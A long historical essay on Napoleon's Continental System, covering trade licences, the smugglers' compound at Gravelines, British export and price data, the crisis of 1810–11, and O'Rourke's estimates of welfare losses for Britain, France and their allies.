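Auctions of confiscated goods raised nearly 150 million francs more in the last months of 1810, according to the nineteenth-century historian Adolphe Thiers. Henry Brougham thought that plunder explained the whole policy. According to Hansard, he told the Commons on 3 March 1812 that the French had seized £9 million or £10 million of British merchants' property in 1810, and called this "the secret of Buonaparté's relaxations". The auctions raised about £6 million, and much of what they sold belonged to continental merchants, which suggests that his figure was too high. But he was right that confiscation, at least for a time, raised more money than the duties.

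### Cargoes for the sea

Napoleon wanted the licences to increase French exports as well as raise money. With few exceptions, a ship that brought in goods under licence had to take out French or Italian products of at least the same value, usually silks and other textiles, wine or brandy. Some licences required a ship to carry grain from a German port to Dunkirk and on to England, return to Dunkirk with naval stores, and then take French wine, silks and manufactures to Hamburg.

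The British government banned imports of French manufactures, which in any case could not compete with British ones. A French shipper bound for London still had to load goods of a value fixed by his licence, even though he could not sell them there. The licence could not easily control their quality, so he bought the cheapest goods he could find, such as cloth years out of fashion, and declared them at whatever value he needed. He then threw these goods, known in the trade as *rossignols* ("nightingales"), overboard at sea. Members of the French Council of Commerce and Industry said openly in 1812 that shippers did this.

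Other merchants lied about how much they were exporting. In 1813 the Bordeaux firm of Clamageran declared a shipment of wine at three times its real size and seven times its real value. At that rate, a firm that wanted to import 70,000 francs' worth of sugar needed to send out only 10,000 francs' worth of wine. Marzagalli describes police and customs checks in Bordeaux as rather weak, so Clamageran ran little risk.

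Heckscher concludes from this that a government can often stop a transaction by forbidding it, but when it orders people to trade, it usually gets only the appearance of trade. The failure also worked against Napoleon's theory about gold. He had wanted French goods to pay for the sugar, but silk thrown into the Channel earned nothing in London, so the importer still had to find coin or bills of exchange.

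### The British licences

The British government granted more than 18,000 licences in 1810. By almost all accounts, they covered most of Britain's foreign trade and much of the rest of the world's shipping. A single licence cost £13 or £14, about a seventeenth of Napoleon's highest price, and merchants who took many at once paid an extra guinea for each. Even at £14 each, the year's licences would have brought in only about £250,000, or 6.25 million francs. The opposition attacked the licences on many grounds, but as far as Heckscher knew, it never accused ministers of issuing them for the money.

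The licences had a doubtful legal basis. According to Hansard, George Rose of the Board of Trade conceded in the Commons on 29 January 1808 that all such orders were perhaps "in a manner illegal", but said that foreign trade would be impossible without them. Ministers later argued, more convincingly, that merchants would need licences even without the Orders in Council, because trading with an enemy was a crime unless the king permitted it. Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, said in 1812 that the Orders accounted for less than a fifth of the licences.

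Licences let British ministers change policy without announcing it. An Order of April 1809 seemed a large concession because it opened much of northern Europe to neutral ships, but the government kept many of the old rules as conditions for granting a licence. It could also treat one enemy differently from another. Norwegians got licences easily from 1809 to 1811, although their king was at war with Britain, because Britain needed their timber. When ministers wanted to put pressure on Norway, they demanded security of £3,000 or £4,000 for each licence, which nobody there could raise. Like Napoleon, they also made exports a condition of some import licences, though it is unclear which side copied the other. A merchant might get leave to import wine if he promised to send out colonial goods, which people on the Continent did want.

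Officials had so much discretion that the system was open to abuse. While making out nine or ten thousand licences, a clerk at the Board of Trade mistakenly allowed two merchants to import spirits from Holland, which the Board was refusing to almost everyone else. Alexander Baring, of the banking family, said such permission was worth £15,000, according to Hansard's record of the Commons debate of 18 February 1812. People traded licences openly in Gothenburg, Amsterdam and even Bordeaux, and one fetched 500 florins in Amsterdam. Hull, Aberdeen and other ports petitioned against the licence system in 1812, complaining that it gave British shipowners' business to foreigners, some of them Napoleon's subjects. In 1810, thirty-seven ships had sailed unhindered from Archangel to Holland.

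Lord Lansdowne, speaking for the opposition, counted 6,000 licences for foreign ships, up from 2,000. Bathurst replied that British ships would be captured in enemy ports, so Britain had to use foreign ships or give up the trade.

### Whose policy did the licences serve?

Heckscher argues that licensing helped Britain but worked against Napoleon, because the two governments had opposite aims. British ministers wanted to sell to the Continent on their own terms. Lord Wellesley, then foreign secretary, wrote in 1811 that their object was "not to crush the trade with the Continent" but to stop Napoleon from crushing Britain's. A licence from either government therefore served British policy. Napoleon wanted no trade between Britain and the Continent, and every licence, including his own, weakened the blockade.

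Bathurst made the same point at the time, telling the Lords that France could either hurt itself by enforcing its decrees strictly or help Britain by relaxing them. In the autumn of 1811 the Danish minister in Paris reported that France had no trade left except with England and wanted to keep that trade for itself. British ministers had hoped to bring about almost exactly this situation.

By 1810 smugglers were already bringing large amounts of colonial goods into Europe, and a duty could divert their income to Napoleon without helping Britain. Suppose that smugglers bring 1,000 tons of cotton a year into France, at a cost of 8 francs a kilogram for insurance and bribes. They and their accomplices share 8 million francs. If the state admits cotton at a duty of 8 francs a kilogram, the same 1,000 tons arrive and the treasury gets the 8 million. If soldiers then raise the cost of smuggling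 to 10 francs, the state can charge 10. Imports might fall to 900 tons, so the treasury would collect 9 million francs while British merchants sold a tenth less.

Napoleon seems to have expected something like this. In October 1810 he told his brother Jérôme, king of Westphalia, that the tariff would both increase his income and reduce consumption of colonial goods. Heckscher considers this muddled, because a duty earns nothing on the goods it keeps out. But a government can still collect a high duty on the goods that come in. In 1811 French revenue rose while British exports to northern Europe collapsed, which fits Napoleon's expectation better than Heckscher's criticism.

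The tariff therefore made sense as a fallback to raise revenue, but the licences are harder to defend. They let ships fetch sugar from London by sea, which was far cheaper than carting it across Germany and smuggling it over the Rhine. Napoleon was thus removing one of the few burdens he had managed to put on British trade with France. Strasbourg, which had prospered as the main depot for imports into France, lost that business.

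Napoleon still demanded that Russia and the German states give up trade with Britain, a sacrifice that made sense only if the ban was real, while he sold permits for that same trade. He wanted the British government to believe that Europe would stay closed until Britain made peace, but ministers could see from his licences that he needed the trade too. The policy of 1810 would have been reasonable if he had settled for revenue and stopped trying to bankrupt Britain. He kept both aims, and after 1810 his treasury earned revenue from the imports he was trying to end.

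### The smugglers' town at Gravelines

On the Channel coast, the French government invited in English smugglers, whom its officials called *smogglers*. Napoleon wrote to his finance minister in May 1810 that he wanted to encourage food exports and draw in foreign money. He preferred to admit the smugglers only at Dunkirk, unless current practice required him to receive them at Flushing as well. *Napoleon and the 'City of Smugglers', 1810–1814* (Daly, 2007) reports that English crews ran contraband to and from Dunkirk and nearby Gravelines with his encouragement from 1810 to 1814. At Gravelines the French built a special compound for up to 300 of them, which became known as the "city of smugglers".

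The crews arrived with gold guineas, English newspapers and French prisoners of war who had escaped from Britain. They went home with French textiles, brandy and gin. The archives used in Daly's companion article, *English Smugglers, the Channel, and the Napoleonic Wars, 1800–1814* (2007), show that French officials drew up monthly tables of the boats that entered and left, with the value of what they brought and took away. French merchants had to apply for cards before they could deal with the smugglers. Meanwhile, British customs officers at Dover were catching English fishing boats on their way to or from Gravelines.

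Dunkirk escaped the general slump in the French ports thanks to this business, so Napoleon's threat in 1811 to move the smugglers elsewhere was serious for the town. Boucher de Perthes, a customs officer at Boulogne, wrote that the smugglers were "capable of everything except what is good" and spied for both sides.

This exemption fitted Napoleon's economic ideas better than any of his others. It brought gold into France and sent French products out, and the smugglers, unlike the licensed shippers, had an incentive to deliver the textiles rather than dump them at sea. But it did little to help him break British credit, which no longer depended on the Bank of England's gold, and some of the guineas that entered France went on, through Rothschild, to Wellington's army.

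## What the blockade did to the British economy

Napoleon expected the closed ports to ruin British exporters, even though he sold exemptions from his own decrees. In 1808 they lost half their sales in northern Europe but found other customers. Napoleon came closest to ruining them in 1811, when northern Europe was closed again and many of the other customers had stopped buying or had never paid. Merchants went bankrupt and textile workers lost their jobs.

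### Exports year by year

The table gives Britain's exports of cotton cloth and other cotton manufactures, and of cotton yarn, in millions of pounds. The figures are official values, so they show changes in quantity. Heckscher reprints them, and the notes on markets follow his account.

| Year | Cotton manufactures | Cotton yarn | What happened in the main markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 9.8 | 0.7 | Napoleon issues the Berlin Decree in November |
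| 1807 | 9.7 | 0.6 | Northern Europe takes £10.8 million of British and colonial goods |
| 1808 | 12.5 | 0.5 | Northern Europe takes £5.4 million; the United States is closed; the Mediterranean and South America buy more |
| 1809 | 18.4 | 1.0 | Northern Europe takes £14.6 million; trade with America revives |
| 1810 | 17.9 | 1.1 | The United States is fully open; re-exports fall by 19 per cent |
| 1811 | 11.5 | 0.5 | Sales to northern Europe collapse, those to the United States almost disappear and those to South America drop; Portugal buys more |
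| 1812 | 15.7 | 0.8 | South American trade recovers; French troops leave the North Sea coast |
| 1814 | 16.5 | 1.1 | Napoleon abdicates; Britain is at war with the United States |

The regional totals use the prices exporters declared, so they are not directly comparable with the cotton columns. A fire at the London Custom House destroyed the records for 1813.

Even in 1811, the worst year, British merchants exported 18 per cent more cotton cloth than in 1806. Their total exports in 1808 were about £50 million, almost the same as the year before, although they had lost half their recorded sales in northern Europe and American ports were shut. Sales to Mediterranean countries made up for most of the European loss. Heckscher suspected that the customs figures overstate this loss, because other evidence points to considerably larger shipments to northern Europe that year.

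Yarn exports are a better guide to the blockade's effect than cloth exports, because British mills sold their yarn largely to weavers on the Continent, while merchants could also sell finished cloth in other markets. In 1808 cloth exports rose by 29 per cent while yarn exports fell by 22 per cent. In 1809, when the European coast was badly guarded, yarn exports more than doubled. In 1811 they fell by 54 per cent, while cloth exports fell by 36 per cent.

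Sugar and coffee were harder still to redirect. In 1805 continental Europe took 38 per cent of Britain's exports of its own products, but 79 per cent of its re-exports of foreign and colonial goods. The United States took only 5 per cent of the re-exports, and the rest of the world 16 per cent. A Manchester manufacturer who lost his German customers might try selling in Brazil, but there was no point in sending coffee there.

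### Skates for Rio de Janeiro

The South American boom began in 1806, when Sir Home Popham, second in command of a British naval expedition, captured Buenos Aires without authorisation. He sent home eight wagonloads of silver and a circular to Britain's manufacturing towns listing the goods that would sell there. The British had to abandon the city before the goods arrived, but the silver kept merchants interested in the region.

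British exporters got another chance to sell overseas when the Portuguese court moved to Brazil at the end of 1807 and Spain rose against Napoleon in 1808. Mawe, an English traveller living in Rio de Janeiro, reported that more Manchester goods arrived within a few weeks than people there had bought in the previous twenty years. Some exporters sent goods unsuited to the climate, such as ice skates. The warehouses overflowed, and valuable merchandise lay on the beach for weeks.

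British ministers took these exports as proof that Napoleon had failed. George Rose of the Board of Trade admitted he could not explain them, but thought that "every prohibitory measure of Bonaparte's had utterly failed of its object". Sir Francis d'Ivernois, a Swiss writer who had become a British subject, told Napoleon in an epigram on the title page of a pamphlet that the people he was starving would die only of being overweight. As late as the budget debate of May 1810, even William Huskisson, an economic expert in the opposition, thought the country was doing well.

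The new trade lasted, but on a smaller scale than the speculators had hoped. O'Rourke cites figures showing that Latin America took 3.3 per cent of Britain's manufactured exports in 1804–06 and 6.3 per cent in 1814–16. By the mid-1820s its share was 15 per cent.

### The crash of 1810

The boom ended in July and August 1810, when exporters found that their South American buyers could not pay. By 1 August, five Manchester firms had failed with combined debts of £2 million. By the end of the year, people were reporting bankruptcies in the town every hour.

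The losses spread through bills of exchange. When a manufacturer sold cloth to an exporter on credit, he drew up a bill that the exporter had to pay on a set date some months later. The manufacturer could get cash at once by selling the bill to a bank at a discount. If the exporter failed before the date, the bank demanded its money from the manufacturer, who had usually spent it on wages and cotton. If the manufacturer could not pay either, the bank bore the loss. Scottish manufacturers were among the worst affected, and the failures reached hardware as well as cotton.

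Dealers in colonial goods were also in trouble. Britain imported more cotton and sugar in 1810 than in any other year between 1803 and 1815. South Americans who did pay usually paid in produce, and British forces had captured French colonies whose crops now came to London. American ships were also free to bring cotton. The big new warehouses at the London docks encouraged middlemen to buy and wait for better prices.

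Napoleon then closed Britain's trade outlets one after another. In July 1810 he annexed Holland, which completely stopped its trade with Britain for a time, and that autumn he sent troops and customs officers against smugglers along the German coast. A leading dealer in West Indian produce became insolvent, bringing down his bankers and the provincial banks that dealt with them. In February 1811 merchants and manufacturers meeting in London complained that Britain had become a warehouse for half the world and that "the goods became a burthen" because Napoleon had shut off its customers.

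Louis Simond, the French-American traveller, visited the West India docks in August 1811. "At present...the giant receives, but sends nothing away," he wrote. The docks had hired extra warehouses elsewhere, and the export section was deserted.

Prices fell accordingly. These are British quotations that Heckscher took from contemporary price lists, in shillings (s) and pence (d):

| Goods | Before | After |
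|---|---|---|
| Coffee from Saint-Domingue, per hundredweight | 96–105s (January 1810) | 36–42s (March 1811) |
| White Havana sugar, per hundredweight | 60–75s (July 1810) | 38–51s (November 1810) |
| Georgia cotton, per pound | 21–22d (January 1810) | 10½–12¼d (June 1811) |
| Spanish wool, per pound | 13–14s (April 1810) | 7–8s (April 1811) |

In March 1811 the American ban on British goods closed another large market, just as merchants were trying to recover from the first failures. The merchants' difficulties began to ease that summer, but textile workers waited longer for relief, and unemployment remained severe for most of 1812. From November 1811 bands of workers calling themselves Luddites, after a probably imaginary leader, Ned Ludd, destroyed looms and other machines on a large scale.

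### How much of the crisis Napoleon caused

Napoleon may have been wrong to see the bankruptcies, the riots and the falling pound as the results of his own policy. Merchants were failing in Paris, Amsterdam, Hamburg, Prussia, Switzerland and above all New York at about the same time, and a blockade aimed at Britain would not by itself have produced a crisis in all those places. Governments had spent years opening and closing markets without warning, and merchants everywhere had bet heavily on what those governments would do next.

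The South American debts had little to do with the Continental System. British exporters would probably have rushed to Brazil and the Spanish colonies even if Hamburg had been open, and they chose to sell on credit to buyers they knew almost nothing about. Huskisson and others in the opposition blamed the Bank of England for making that credit too easy by issuing too many notes. Heckscher thinks this probably made the crisis come sooner. Napoleon bore some indirect responsibility, since his invasion of Spain had opened the Spanish colonies to British merchants, but he had not planned for these new markets to ruin Manchester.

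The American ban came about partly because Napoleon pretended to repeal his decrees. The ban was a diplomatic success for him and did a great deal of damage to the British economy, but closing European ports would not have brought it about.

The blockade's effect is clearest in the glut of colonial goods. In 1810 Britain exported about as much of its own produce as in 1809, but its re-exports fell by 19 per cent. Both fell in 1811. Debts in South America do not fully explain this pattern, because they should have hurt cloth exporters first and coffee dealers much less. Coffee dealers suffered because Europe was their only large market and the blockade kept them from selling their stock there, though they had also bought too much of it.

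The writer of a Liverpool letter of November 1810 gave much the same causes, blaming the numerous bankruptcies on enormous imports of colonial and American produce while trade with the Continent was "cramped", as well as on shipments to South America and speculation on American policy. Heckscher concludes that the blockade was a partial cause of the crisis but not the main one. This seems right for 1810 but is less certain for 1811. Merchants might have coped with the loss of any one market, but northern Europe, the United States and South America all bought less that year.

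### Heckscher and Crouzet on the damage

According to O'Rourke, the two main historians of the blockade disagreed about whether it could be enforced. Heckscher emphasised smuggling and corruption, and thought it hopeless to try to make people obey the decrees. François Crouzet, in a French study of the British economy under the blockade (second edition 1987), accepted that corrupt officials let goods through but argued that British industry suffered whenever Napoleon enforced the decrees properly. By his account that happened twice, from mid-1807 to mid-1808 and from spring 1810 to winter 1812.

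Heckscher and Crouzet were partly answering different questions. Heckscher mainly wanted to know whether the blockade could have defeated Britain, while Crouzet wanted to know when and how badly it hurt. Heckscher even wrote that Napoleon's hopes of disrupting the British economy were "very nearly fulfilled" in 1810–11. But his general conclusion implies that leaks defeated the policy from start to finish, in which case British exports should not have depended much on how closely French troops guarded the coast.

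Britain's recorded sales to northern Europe rose and fell with French enforcement, although the decrees were in force throughout. Sales halved in 1808, after the French had tightened their watch, and in 1809 they rose to more than two and a half times their 1808 level while Napoleon's army was busy in Austria. They collapsed in 1811, when Marshal Davout's troops were on the coast.

A fall in total British exports in 1808 or 1811 does not show how much damage Napoleon did by himself, because the United States was also restricting trade with Britain. American ports were closed for the second half of Crouzet's first period, and the American ban on British goods covered most of his second. Ellis, in the encyclopedia entry *Continental System*, points out that the blockade did most harm when tight control in Europe coincided with a break in trade with America, because British merchants then most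 needed somewhere else to sell.

The most useful evidence would come from the two periods when Europe was closed and America was open, roughly July to December 1807 and August 1810 to February 1811. If Heckscher's emphasis is right, shipments to northern Europe should have held up fairly well in those months, and the gap between prices in London and Hamburg should have stayed close to the ordinary cost of smuggling. If Crouzet's is right, shipments should have dropped and the gap should have widened before America closed. Monthly export records by port would help, as would the papers of bankrupt firms, which could show whether their unpaid debts were in Hamburg or Buenos Aires. Historians could also compare unemployment in trades that sold mainly to Europe with unemployment in those that sold mainly to America.

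Some of the evidence from the second period favours Crouzet. The price of coffee had already fallen by about 60 per cent when the American ban began in March 1811, and Americans had never bought much coffee from Britain. But the record imports of 1810 must account for part of the fall, and prices alone cannot show how much.

Heckscher's evidence on lasting damage is stronger. He compares yearly averages for 1801–05, the Continental System (1807–12) and the first years of peace (1816–20). Shipments of coal from Newcastle and Sunderland rose by 15 per cent between the first and second periods, and by 14 per cent between the second and third. Net imports of raw cotton rose from 57 million pounds in weight a year to 80 million and then to 130 million, growing by between 5 and 6 per cent a year in both intervals. (Heckscher gives the second rise as 89 per cent, but his own totals give 63.) Invention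 also continued. Calico printers adopted a faster way of engraving their cylinders in 1808, and a lace-making machine appeared in 1809.

However, six-year averages are a poor test of Crouzet's argument. They combine the boom of 1809 with the slump of 1811, and the boom did not make up for the wages that workers lost in 1811. The averages also cannot show whether British industry would have grown even faster with Europe open.

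### O'Rourke's estimate

O'Rourke's 2005 study of several countries between 1780 and 1830 estimates the combined cost of all the trade disruption of 1807–14. That disruption included Napoleon's blockade, the British navy's blockade of France, the Orders in Council, the American embargo and the Anglo-American war.

He first compared the quantities each country traded in 1807–14 with normal growth, which he estimated by fitting a smooth curve to the country's trade figures. British exports were 4.1 per cent below the curve and imports 2.1 per cent above it, differences too small to distinguish from chance. French and American imports were about half the level expected from normal growth, and American exports were more than a third below it.

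Because smuggling could distort these figures, O'Rourke turned to prices, as Frankel had done for the American embargo. An effective blockade makes imports scarce and expensive, while exports pile up and become cheap. Britain imported wheat and exported textiles, and in 1807–14 wheat was 41 per cent more expensive relative to textiles than it would otherwise have been. In France, which imported textiles, they were 20 per cent more expensive relative to wheat. A bad harvest across Europe would have raised the relative price of wheat in both countries, so the opposite movements suggest that something was keeping the two markets apart. O'Rourke concludes in his 2006 companion study, *War and Welfare*, that Crouzet was right to insist that the blockade affected Britain.

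Napoleon aimed to stop British exports, but much of the blockade's effect on Britain came from higher shipping costs, which made imports more expensive. Bringing a quarter of wheat from the Baltic cost 30 to 50 shillings in 1810, compared with 4s 6d in 1837. The economic historian Glenn Hueckel estimated that wartime freight, insurance and licences made up 25 to 40 per cent of the price of wheat in Britain in 1812. Timber from Memel, on the Baltic, was almost impossible to get in 1808, and importers switched to American timber.

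Britain could still import goods from outside Europe because its navy controlled the sea routes. Relative to textiles, the price of sugar rose 37 per cent in Britain and that of raw cotton only 5 per cent. Both rose far more on the Continent.

O'Rourke also calculated each country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. Britain's were worsening anyway, because machines were making its cotton exports cheaper every year, so he again measured the difference from a smooth curve. He then used a very simple model of an economy to estimate how much worse off this difference made people, as a percentage of their income. The people in the model make one good for themselves and another to trade for an imported good. When the import becomes more expensive, they buy less of it and make more for themselves.

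A rough rule gives almost the same answer:

loss as a share of income ≈ imports as a share of income × rise in the relative price of imports.

The British spent £15.70 of every £100 of income on imports. If those imports became 11.9 per cent more expensive, buying the same quantity would cost another £1.87, or nearly 1.9 per cent of income. The losses in the model are usually a little smaller because people can switch to goods made in Britain. All figures in the table are in per cent, and the ranges in the last column come from different assumptions about how readily people switch.

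| Country | Rise in relative import prices | Imports as share of income | Rough rule | Yearly loss in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 11.9 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 1.7–1.8 |
| France | 61.2 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.6–3.8 |
| United States | 49.4 | 13.0 | 6.4 | 4.4–5.9 |
| Sweden | 8.6 | 15.0 | 1.3 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Sweden, 1810–14 only | 21.0 | 15.0 | 3.2 | 2.6–3.0 |

On the more plausible assumptions, France lost 3 to 4 per cent of its income each year, about twice Britain's share, and the United States lost 5 to 6 per cent. France had by far the largest rise in import prices, but it lost less than the United States because it imported so little. American losses were highest in 1814, when the British navy was blockading the American coast. Over the eight years, with later losses discounted at 5 per cent a year, Britain's total loss came to 12 per cent of one year's income, France's to 22 per cent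 and the United States' to 36 per cent.

The companion study tests these results against a much wider range of assumptions, including how easily producers can switch between exports and goods for the home market. Britain's yearly loss stays between 1.4 and 1.9 per cent. France's ranges from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent, but is smaller than Britain's only when both kinds of switching are implausibly easy. The ranking of the three countries is therefore more certain than the size of France's loss.

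The 1.8 per cent figure for Britain is not an estimate of the harm done by Napoleon's blockade. The relative price of British imports peaked in 1809, the best year of the period for British cotton exports, and in 1814, when the blockade had collapsed and Britain was fighting the United States. Neither year falls in the periods when Crouzet thinks Napoleon was enforcing his decrees well.

The method may also understate the damage in the years that mattered most to Napoleon. O'Rourke acknowledges that his model assumes full employment, so it leaves out the cost of the unemployment that Crouzet found in 1808 and 1811–12. It also counts cheaper imports as a gain, which makes it badly suited to a crisis in which too many imports were stuck in Britain. When the price of coffee collapsed in London in 1811, British coffee drinkers benefited, but the merchants who owned the coffee were going bankrupt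 because they could not sell it abroad.

### Why the government did not make peace

O'Rourke's figure still gives a useful sense of scale. By the end of the wars the British government was taking about 18 per cent of national income in taxes. A loss of around 2 per cent a year was unpleasant, but it was about a tenth of that. Even if unemployment doubled the loss in 1811, it would have been far too small to stop the government from paying for the war.

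A crisis in exports also gave ministers time to respond. Heckscher points out that manufacturers who cannot sell can go on producing for stock, with public loans if necessary, whereas a country that cannot get essential imports has no such remedy. Napoleon should have understood this, because he was lending money to French manufacturers for the same purpose. In March 1811 a committee of the House of Commons proposed lending up to £6 million in Treasury bills to firms whose money was tied up in South America and elsewhere, as the government had lent to merchants in 1793. Huskisson objected that too much credit had caused the crisis and that more would make it worse. Few members liked the plan, but none wanted to be blamed for blocking it, and it passed.

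Parliament did nothing comparable for the workers. When cotton workers in Lancashire and Scotland petitioned for help, another committee took eight days to reject their request. It reported that financial aid would be "utterly inefficacious as to every good purpose". Its members included Sir Robert Peel, a major cotton manufacturer who sincerely wanted to improve workers' conditions. Heckscher thinks the committee members believed that relief would keep people in an industry that could no longer employ them. One member of Parliament wanted the workers to move into farming.

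Even so, the Luddites did not turn against the government, and hardly any of the unemployed could vote. Heckscher attributes their restraint to national character, contrasting phlegmatic Englishmen with peoples more used to state help, but this explanation is weak. The timing of the crisis is at least as likely to have mattered, because the merchants and manufacturers, who had more influence in Parliament, were already recovering when the riots began.

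Wellington's successes helped exports to Portugal grow from the spring of 1811, and by February 1812 trade with South America was healthy again. British merchants exported 36 per cent more cotton cloth in 1812 than in 1811. The opposition used the economic distress to demand the withdrawal of the Orders in Council, which would win back American customers without any concession to Napoleon.

By then Napoleon had doubts about the blockade. On 13 January 1812, while the Luddites were still breaking machines, he dictated a note to his Council of Merchants and Manufacturers about granting licences to import as much sugar, coffee, cotton and indigo as his empire needed. Importers would have to pay heavy duties and export French goods in return. He hoped to raise 200 million francs a year in customs revenue. "Without doubt this is very advantageous for England," he admitted, but he thought France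 would gain more. He never formally adopted the scheme, and within four months he had left for the war with Russia.

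## What it cost France and its allies

France lost about twice the share of its income that Britain did during the blockade years and, judging by prices, the Dutch seem to have fared worse than the French. Napoleon had set out to stop Europe from buying British goods, but he also cut it off from sugar, coffee and raw cotton, much of which came from places Britain did not own.

### Why overseas goods became so expensive

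By 1808 almost nobody could lawfully carry colonial goods to a continental port. Napoleon's decrees kept out British ships, and the British navy kept French and Dutch ships in harbour. American ships had filled the gap until late 1807, when Britain, France and the United States all tightened their shipping rules within six weeks. Europeans could not grow coffee themselves, though they could weave more cloth to replace what they had bought from Manchester.

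O'Rourke found that prices rose at different times for different products. In France and the Netherlands, sugar was expensive throughout the wars because of the revolt in Saint-Domingue and British attacks on colonial shipping. Raw cotton became expensive only in the blockade years, when American ships also stopped coming. In Germany, both prices rose only after Napoleon had extended his policy eastwards. At least two governments therefore caused the cotton shortage, and their measures came too close together to tell how much each contributed.

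The table shows how much more expensive overseas goods were in 1807–12, in per cent. O'Rourke measured Dutch and French prices relative to textiles, and German prices relative to cotton yarn. His French prices begin only in 1798, so he could not compare them with pre-war levels.

| Country | Goods | Above pre-war level | Above post-war level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Sugar | 577 | 277 |
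| Netherlands | Pepper | 167 | 161 |
| Netherlands | Raw cotton | 39 | 90 |
| France | Raw cotton | – | 124 |
| France | Sugar | – | 53 |
| France | Coffee | – | 50 |
| Germany | Coffee | – | 197 |
| Germany | Sugar | – | 190 |
| Germany | Raw cotton | – | 169 |

A rise of 577 per cent means that a pound of sugar in Amsterdam cost nearly seven times as much cloth as before the wars. Part of the rise may reflect cheaper cloth, since machines were lowering the cost of making it. The post-war comparison has the opposite bias, because cloth was even cheaper by then, but even by that comparison sugar had cost almost four times as much cloth as it did after the wars.

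Heckscher expected countries that still traded freely with Britain to benefit, because British merchants would send them the goods they could not sell elsewhere. O'Rourke checked this for Sweden, which stayed outside the System until 1810, and found that imports did not become cheaper there in 1808 and 1809. Over the whole period from 1807 to 1812, the price of textiles relative to bar iron, Sweden's main export, was 118 per cent higher than before the wars.

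Most people on the Continent did not go short of necessities. In the chapter *Effects on the Rest of the Continent* (Econlib), Heckscher writes that the only consumer goods in short supply were coffee, sugar and, to some extent, tobacco. Outside Norway, food was no great problem before the winter of 1811–12, and respectable households kept large stores of linen and clothing. The complaints he found were mostly about unemployment among people whose work depended on ships or on raw materials from overseas.

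### Silent ports and unsold grain

In March 1808 the American consul at Bordeaux reported, "Grass is growing in the streets of this city." Crouzet quotes him as saying that the harbour was empty except for two fishing schooners from Massachusetts and three or four vessels without cargo. Thousands of people in the port were out of work.

Marseille had lost much of its trade before the System began. The British had blockaded it in the 1790s, and Livorno, in neutral Tuscany, had replaced it as the region's leading port. Cotton from the eastern Mediterranean should have been one of Marseille's advantages, but ships could not safely bring it, so carters hauled it through Bosnia. By June 1811, this cotton cost 1.28 francs a kilogram in London and, according to the consular reports that Heckscher reprints, about 9 francs in Paris, including at least 2 francs of duty.

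Hamburg had profited from the earlier war. Its revenue from duties on trade tripled between 1793 and 1799, and the number of people on poor relief halved within ten years. By 1810 its sugar refineries were short of raw sugar and English coal, and the French customs director estimated that one inhabitant in six lived off smuggling. That August his officers seized 9,300 kilograms of colonial goods at the gate towards Altona. Marzagalli thinks this was at most 5 per cent of what smugglers carried through, which implies that they carried at least 186 tons that month.

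Holland lost its carrying trade completely. Its fishermen could not get enough salt to preserve their catch, and its distillers had too few customers for their gin. King Louis told his brother Napoleon, with good reason, that the country could not bear the closing of its ports.

Denmark had been a profitable neutral until the British attacked Copenhagen. In 1807, 30 per cent of Britain's re-exports went to Denmark, mostly for Hamburg merchants to send on into Germany. The Danes lost this trade but gained a small, sheltered cloth industry. Copenhagen had 22 cloth looms in 1807 and 213 in 1814, but only 74 by 1825.

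Sugar became more expensive, but grain prices fell because growers had trouble shipping the surplus they had produced for Britain. In Prussia east of the Elbe, the price of grain fell by 60 to 80 per cent between 1806 and 1810, while stocks of timber rotted at Memel. At Bremen, the price of wheat fell by 62 per cent between 1806 and 1811, while the price of colonial goods rose "many times", according to Heckscher. Even if sugar had only doubled in price, a farmer near Bremen would have had to sell more than five times as much wheat to buy the same amount.

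Shipping recovered quickly wherever the French relaxed their controls. In the year to July 1810, 439 ships sailed from Rostock, in Mecklenburg, and grain exports were correspondingly high. The following year, after Napoleon had introduced his licences, the number of ships fell to 31. Farmers' losses also hurt French exporters because, as Ellis notes in *Continental System*, Baltic landowners who could not sell their crops had less money to spend on French goods.

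### "France first and foremost"

On 23 August 1810 Napoleon wrote to his stepson Eugène in Italy, "My fundamental principle is, France first and foremost". He argued that Britain's merchants dominated trade at sea because Britain was strongest there, so French merchants should dominate it on land. In his view, Italy owed France so much that it should not mind.

The Kingdom of Italy covered the north of the peninsula outside the parts that France had annexed. Napoleon ruled it himself, so nobody could stop him from applying the principle in full:

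1. In 1806 he banned imports of cotton goods from everywhere except France. This shut out Swiss, Saxon, Bohemian and Bavarian manufacturers, whose countries had traded with Italy for centuries.
2. In January 1807 he exempted the Grand Duchy of Berg, a German state on the right bank of the Rhine. He withdrew the exemption in December.
3. In 1808 he strengthened the position of French goods through a commercial treaty between France and Italy, which he concluded with himself as ruler of both.
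4. In 1810 he extended the ban to woollens, forbade foreign goods to cross Italy on their way elsewhere, and allowed exports of raw silk only to Lyon.

Italian producers received no comparable rights in the French market. Napoleon justified the silk rule by saying that the silk would otherwise go to England, since the Germans did not manufacture any, although he knew that the Swiss manufactured it.

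About half of the kingdom's foreign trade was soon with France, but French exports as a whole hardly benefited. They matched the level of the last years before the Revolution in only one year of the Empire, 1806, although France had since annexed several important industrial regions. The Swiss simply took their muslins (fine cotton cloths) to Germany, where they outsold the French, and appeared at the Leipzig fair for the first time in 1808. In the autumn of 1810 one of Napoleon's own commercial agents warned that Swiss and German competitors might now be more dangerous to France than English ones.

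Berg suffered more than Italy, because its manufacturers were good enough to threaten French ones. It included much of what is now the Ruhr, and people called it "a miniature England". Napoleon's officials governed it and made it apply his decrees, but he kept its metal goods and textiles out of France. By the end of 1810 its exports of manufactures had fallen from 55 million francs to 39 million. Its inhabitants begged him to annex them so that they could sell in France. The chamber of commerce in Cologne, on the French bank of the Rhine, urged him to refuse, because Berg's textile firms would then have to move across the river.

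Even annexation did not guarantee access to the French market. After Napoleon annexed Holland and the German coast in 1810, French goods could enter freely, but French customs officers still treated goods from these territories as foreign. Napoleon had promised to abolish the customs line with Holland at the start of 1811, but he kept putting it off, and people in Leyden were still petitioning that year for free trade with the rest of the empire.

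Heckscher thought this policy probably caused more irritation than economic damage. Crouzet is more sceptical of the complaints and calls the charge that Napoleon deliberately tried to destroy Swiss industry "grossly overdone". Swiss hand-spinners were already losing their work to machines, and demand for luxuries fell across Europe after 1810.

The policy did the most damage to the blockade itself, because it weakened the allies' incentive to enforce it. Allied governments that enforced the ban lost customs revenue, popularity and often their best customer for grain. In return, Napoleon could have opened the large French market to them or let his German allies form a customs union, as Beugnot, his chief administrator in Berg, proposed more than once. He did neither, and he offered little else to make up for their losses.

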